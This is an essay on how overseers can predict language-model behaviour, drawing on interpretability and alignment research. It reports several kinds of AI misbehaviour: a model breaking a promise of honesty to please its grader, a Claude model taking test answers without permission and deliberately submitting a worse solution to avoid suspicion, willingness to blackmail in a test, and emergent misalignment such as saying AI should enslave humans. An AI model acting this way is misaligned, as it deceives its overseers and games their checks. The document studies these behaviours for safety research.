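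In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared how difficult people find questions with the errors models make on them. Questions that people found easy tended to be easier for the models too, so human difficulty was of some use in predicting errors. But even the larger models had no level of difficulty at which people could count on either a correct answer or a supervisor spotting the mistake. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, commenting on the work for Science Media Centre Spain, noted that these models tended to give plausible wrong answers instead of avoiding a question. People who don't know an answer often hesitate or say so, and an overseer who waits for that warning will miss many of a model's errors. Schellaert says in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that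 human supervision cannot solve the problem, because people rely on the models too much.

Both studies describe models that are now obsolete. Zhou's group later collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the examples are anecdotal and those models are now old too. Current models make far fewer mistakes on questions of this kind, so an observer who always expects the right answer will usually be correct but will not predict any of the mistakes.

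### How a model added 36 and 59

An overseer who asks a model how it reached an answer may get an explanation that doesn't match what the model did. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the activity inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that used the final 6 and 9 to work out that the sum ended in 5. Together the paths produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

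The explanation probably came from the model's training text. People who write about addition describe carrying, so a network that learns to predict their writing learns to describe carrying too. It has to learn separately how to add, and nothing in its training forces its description to match the method it uses.

Other researchers have found unfamiliar arithmetic inside language models. A summary from IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes models that represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating the helix. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a model that solves several small problems at once, tracking only a remainder in each. The table applies that method to the same sum.

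| Divide by | Remainder of 36 | Remainder of 59 | Remainder of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |

These three remainders fit 95, but also 85 and 105. The model would need something more to determine the tens, such as a larger divisor or a rough estimate.

An overseer who believed the schoolbook explanation would expect a schoolchild's mistakes. A child who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. A model with Claude's two paths could also produce 85 if its rough estimate were ten too low, and an overseer who saw only that answer would wrongly conclude that the model had forgotten to carry. The model could just as easily produce 105, which nobody gets by forgetting to carry.

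People don't always describe their own thinking accurately either. But when one person explains to another how they did a sum, the listener can check the explanation against their own way of adding, which is probably similar. With the model, the same check makes the listener more likely to trust a wrong explanation, because the explanation matches how the listener adds but not how the model does.

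Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an overseer more to read. But Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that this reasoning often does not fully match what the model finally does, and that a model can act on a belief it never writes down.

### Treating the model as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) think that people can nevertheless predict much of what a chatbot will do by treating it as a human-like character. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue this story plausibly, a network has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. In the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text, the network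 learns to do this for many real and fictional people. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, whom users mostly deal with.

On this view, we can reasonably attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as readers do to characters in a novel, without attributing them to the network that generates it. The persona selection model also gives a rule for predicting the effects of training. Each training example should make the Assistant generally more like the sort of character who would respond that way.

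The rule explains some odd results. After researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, it said that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. The idea of a character also explains why chatbots sometimes describe themselves as human. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* mentions Claude telling employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers wrote the start of a private thought in which Claude reminded itself not to reveal its secret goal. The model completed the thought by giving the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in stories about dangerous AI. Its later training is unlikely to have taught it that goal.

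Some patterns of activity appear inside a language model when it processes text about sycophantic or sarcastic people. When researchers artificially strengthen these patterns, the Assistant becomes sycophantic or sarcastic. So the network seems to use the same internal concepts for the Assistant as for the people in its training text, even though its machinery is very different from a brain. This gives overseers some reason to expect their knowledge of people to apply to the Assistant.

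### The actor behind the part

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, think language models are alien minds despite their humanlike text. Their reasoning is that different processes shaped people and language models to do different work. A network can become very good at predicting what people write without becoming like them, just as a sober actor can convincingly play a drunk.

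Yudkowsky and Soares also expect training to produce aims that nobody intended. Natural selection gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar provided energy, and people later invented sweeteners with no calories. Someone who knew only what selection had favoured would not have predicted this. They think a powerful AI's aims could be just as far from what its developers rewarded.

Marks and colleagues do not rule this out. They describe a range of views about how much the character explains. At one extreme, the network is a "masked shoggoth", a monster with aims of its own that plays the Assistant for inscrutable reasons. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims. They say they are unsure how complete their account is.

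A friendly conversation is consistent with either extreme. The addition example supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view of the process, since the model does not add the way a person does. But an unfamiliar way of adding is harmless and does not show that a model has unfamiliar aims. Behaviour that makes no sense for the character would be better evidence of such aims.

Experiments at Google DeepMind have produced behaviour that is at least hard to predict from the character portrayed in the training text. Developers often train one model on answers written by another, called the teacher. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwelcome habits in a version of Gemini trained on example answers, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail people in a contrived test. Filtering out the examples that show such habits often works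 surprisingly poorly. Replacing the answers to some small sets of prompts with another teacher's answers removed both habits, but dropping those prompts altogether did not.

Someone who read the filtered answers to judge the writer's character might have found nothing wrong. Engels and Nanda list persona selection as one of seven possible explanations, so the network may have picked up signs of character that people cannot see. Another possibility is subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from unrelated text because the model that wrote the text had the trait and both models started from the same settings. In either case, an overseer's own sense of character would not be enough to detect the problem.

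### Insecure code and a malicious assistant

A 2025 result is a good test of how far knowledge of people helps. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the answers contained security flaws but did not mention them. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were like this. The group called the effect emergent misalignment. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the researchers rated the real ones highly surprising.

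Marks and colleagues explain the result by the kind of person who would write such code. A person who slips security flaws into someone else's program is more likely than most to be malicious, so training on these examples should make the Assistant more malicious in general.

To illustrate this reasoning with invented numbers, suppose the Assistant could be a careful professional, a careless programmer or a saboteur. When nobody has asked for insecure code, the professional writes it 1 per cent of the time, the careless programmer 20 per cent and the saboteur 90 per cent. Bayes' rule multiplies each character's starting probability by the chance the character would have written the example, then rescales the results so they add up to 100 per cent.

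| Character | Before training (%) | After one example (%) | After three examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful professional | 90 | 25 | Less than 1 |
| Careless programmer | 9 | 50 | 9 |
| Saboteur | 1 | 25 | 91 |

If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a security class, all three characters would be about equally likely to write it, so their probabilities would barely change. Consistent with this, when researchers trained models on the same code but changed the prompts to request the flaws, the models did not become broadly misaligned. This is better evidence for the persona selection model than an explanation of an already known result, because developers can use the technique, called inoculation prompting, to prevent the problem.

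But the explanation depends heavily on the numbers. If careless programmers wrote insecure code as often as saboteurs, the careless programmer would remain nine times as likely as the saboteur, and the same reasoning would predict a sloppy assistant with no wish to harm anyone. The persona selection model does not specify these numbers. The researchers Betley's group surveyed knew as much about human malice as anyone, and they still found the result surprising. Thinking about characters seems most useful here as a source of hypotheses to test, as de Waal recommends for animals.

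Even after the result was known, picturing the model as a human character predicted its answers only roughly. About four in five of its answers to the selected questions were not misaligned, so someone who expected it to answer like a villain every time would usually have been wrong.

### Models that follow the grader

Another way to predict a model's behaviour is to ask what its training rewarded, much as Zach worked out which drops were worth a crow's effort. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically.

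Højmark's team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. The first copy's documents said that the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. The second copy's documents said the reverse. If each copy adopts the style it learned the grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

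Telling a model about only one authority had not worked. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law required a certain style. It adopted the style because it concluded that the leadership would endorse the law, so it appeared to be following the law rather than the leadership. The researchers then checked the two-sided method on three models trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

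They applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. In another test, a model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The first two rows of the table show how often it broke the promise. The last two show how well two simple rules would have predicted its behaviour, calculated from those figures with equal weight for the two sets of documents. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

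| | Early version (%) | Late version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Broke its promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task | 40 | 87 |
| Broke its promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty | 24 | 9 |
| Accuracy of expecting it always to keep its promise | 68 | 52 |
| Accuracy of expecting it to do what the grader rewards | 58 | 89 |

Treating the model as an honest person predicted the early version's behavior better than assuming it would try to get a high score from its grader. For the late version, the honest-person rule was hardly better than guessing, but the grader rule was right almost nine times in ten. More training had made the model easier to predict and less trustworthy. The grader rule is an example of Dennett's intentional stance because it treats the model as wanting a high score, and it does not require the model to resemble a person.

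The researchers knew what the model believed about its grader because they had planted the belief, so an ordinary overseer would find the rule harder to use. Their documents may also have changed the model in other ways. Both sets reduced promise-breaking in the early version to well below its usual rate, probably by drawing attention to honesty, so the 68 per cent may overstate how well the rule that treats the model as honest works.

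The two approaches sometimes lead to the same prediction. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained access to a test's answers without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A human cheat might do the same, and so might any system that pursues a high score and takes its observers into account.

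Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no increase in reward-seeking. If training pressure explains the o3 result, differences in the two models' training, such as its length or range of tasks, should explain why their results differ.

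### How unrewarded habits spread

Training can also spread habits that the grader does not reward. Breeders know a similar effect, although biologists dispute whether it explains the floppy ears of tame foxes. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that an equation from evolutionary biology, which George Price published in 1970, also describes language models. For a trait that can be scored from the text of an answer,

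Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*).

Here *s* is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and *T* is the average of *s* over all the model's answers. The weight *ω* is the probability of an answer after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if answers that show the trait tend to become more probable. If 40 per cent of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step makes each of those answers 1.2 times as probable, the share of flattering answers rises to 48 per cent and the covariance is 0.08. This holds whether the flattery caused the higher scores or only tended to accompany them.

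Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small model that answered four-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint from the user, and only correct answers earned a reward. A random guess would be right a quarter of the time, so a model that was bad at arithmetic could do better by following hints that were right half the time. After training with hints that were right at least half the time, models followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The equation closely tracked this change.

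The equation explains the change step by step but does not forecast it, because *ω* can be calculated only after each step. A forecast has to start from something that developers can measure beforehand. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with two measurements taken before reinforcement learning begins: how common a behaviour already is, and how much better than the alternatives it scores. In its simplest form, the gain in the logarithm of a behaviour's weight from each batch of training is

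Δ*θ* = *k* × *π* × *Ā*,

where *π* is the fraction of answers that show the behaviour, *Ā* is their average advantage in reward and *k* is a constant for the training method. A habit found in 40 per cent of answers with an advantage of 0.2 gains 0.08*k*. One found in 1 per cent of answers gains only 0.02*k*, even if its advantage is ten times as large. Beam's developers compared predictions with actual gains in reward across 318 training runs, and found that using both measurements worked better than relying on how common a behaviour was at the start.

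In the formula, likeness to humans is one factor in predicting a model's behavior from its training. A model that has learned from human writing starts with human habits, and those habits have an advantage when reinforcement learning begins. An overseer who knows people may therefore predict a model's behavior before reinforcement learning more accurately than its behavior afterwards.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to study when those pressures favour reward-seeking, and hypothesises that more varied training makes it more likely.

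As a hypothetical example, if a developer spreads 1,000 training attempts evenly over ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets 100 chances to earn a reward, while a strategy that works on all of them, such as reward-seeking, gets 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, the trick gets only ten chances and the general strategy still gets 1,000. In the simplified model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. This prediction is awkward for developers, who usually vary training to stop a model from learning narrow tricks.

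Even when we know how a model was trained, its behavior can be hard to predict. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model that chose its own reward after each answer. The experiment was run 60 times, using two versions of the question that asked for a reward. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. One finished model claimed human-like feelings, another was a loyal follower of "the Party", and a third praised its own answers as "a full Band 10/10". This was a toy experiment, and letting a model reward itself probably allows more variety than an ordinary grader would. But each finished model was largely consistent across questions, so a person who had read a few of its answers could have predicted the others better than someone who knew only how it had been trained.
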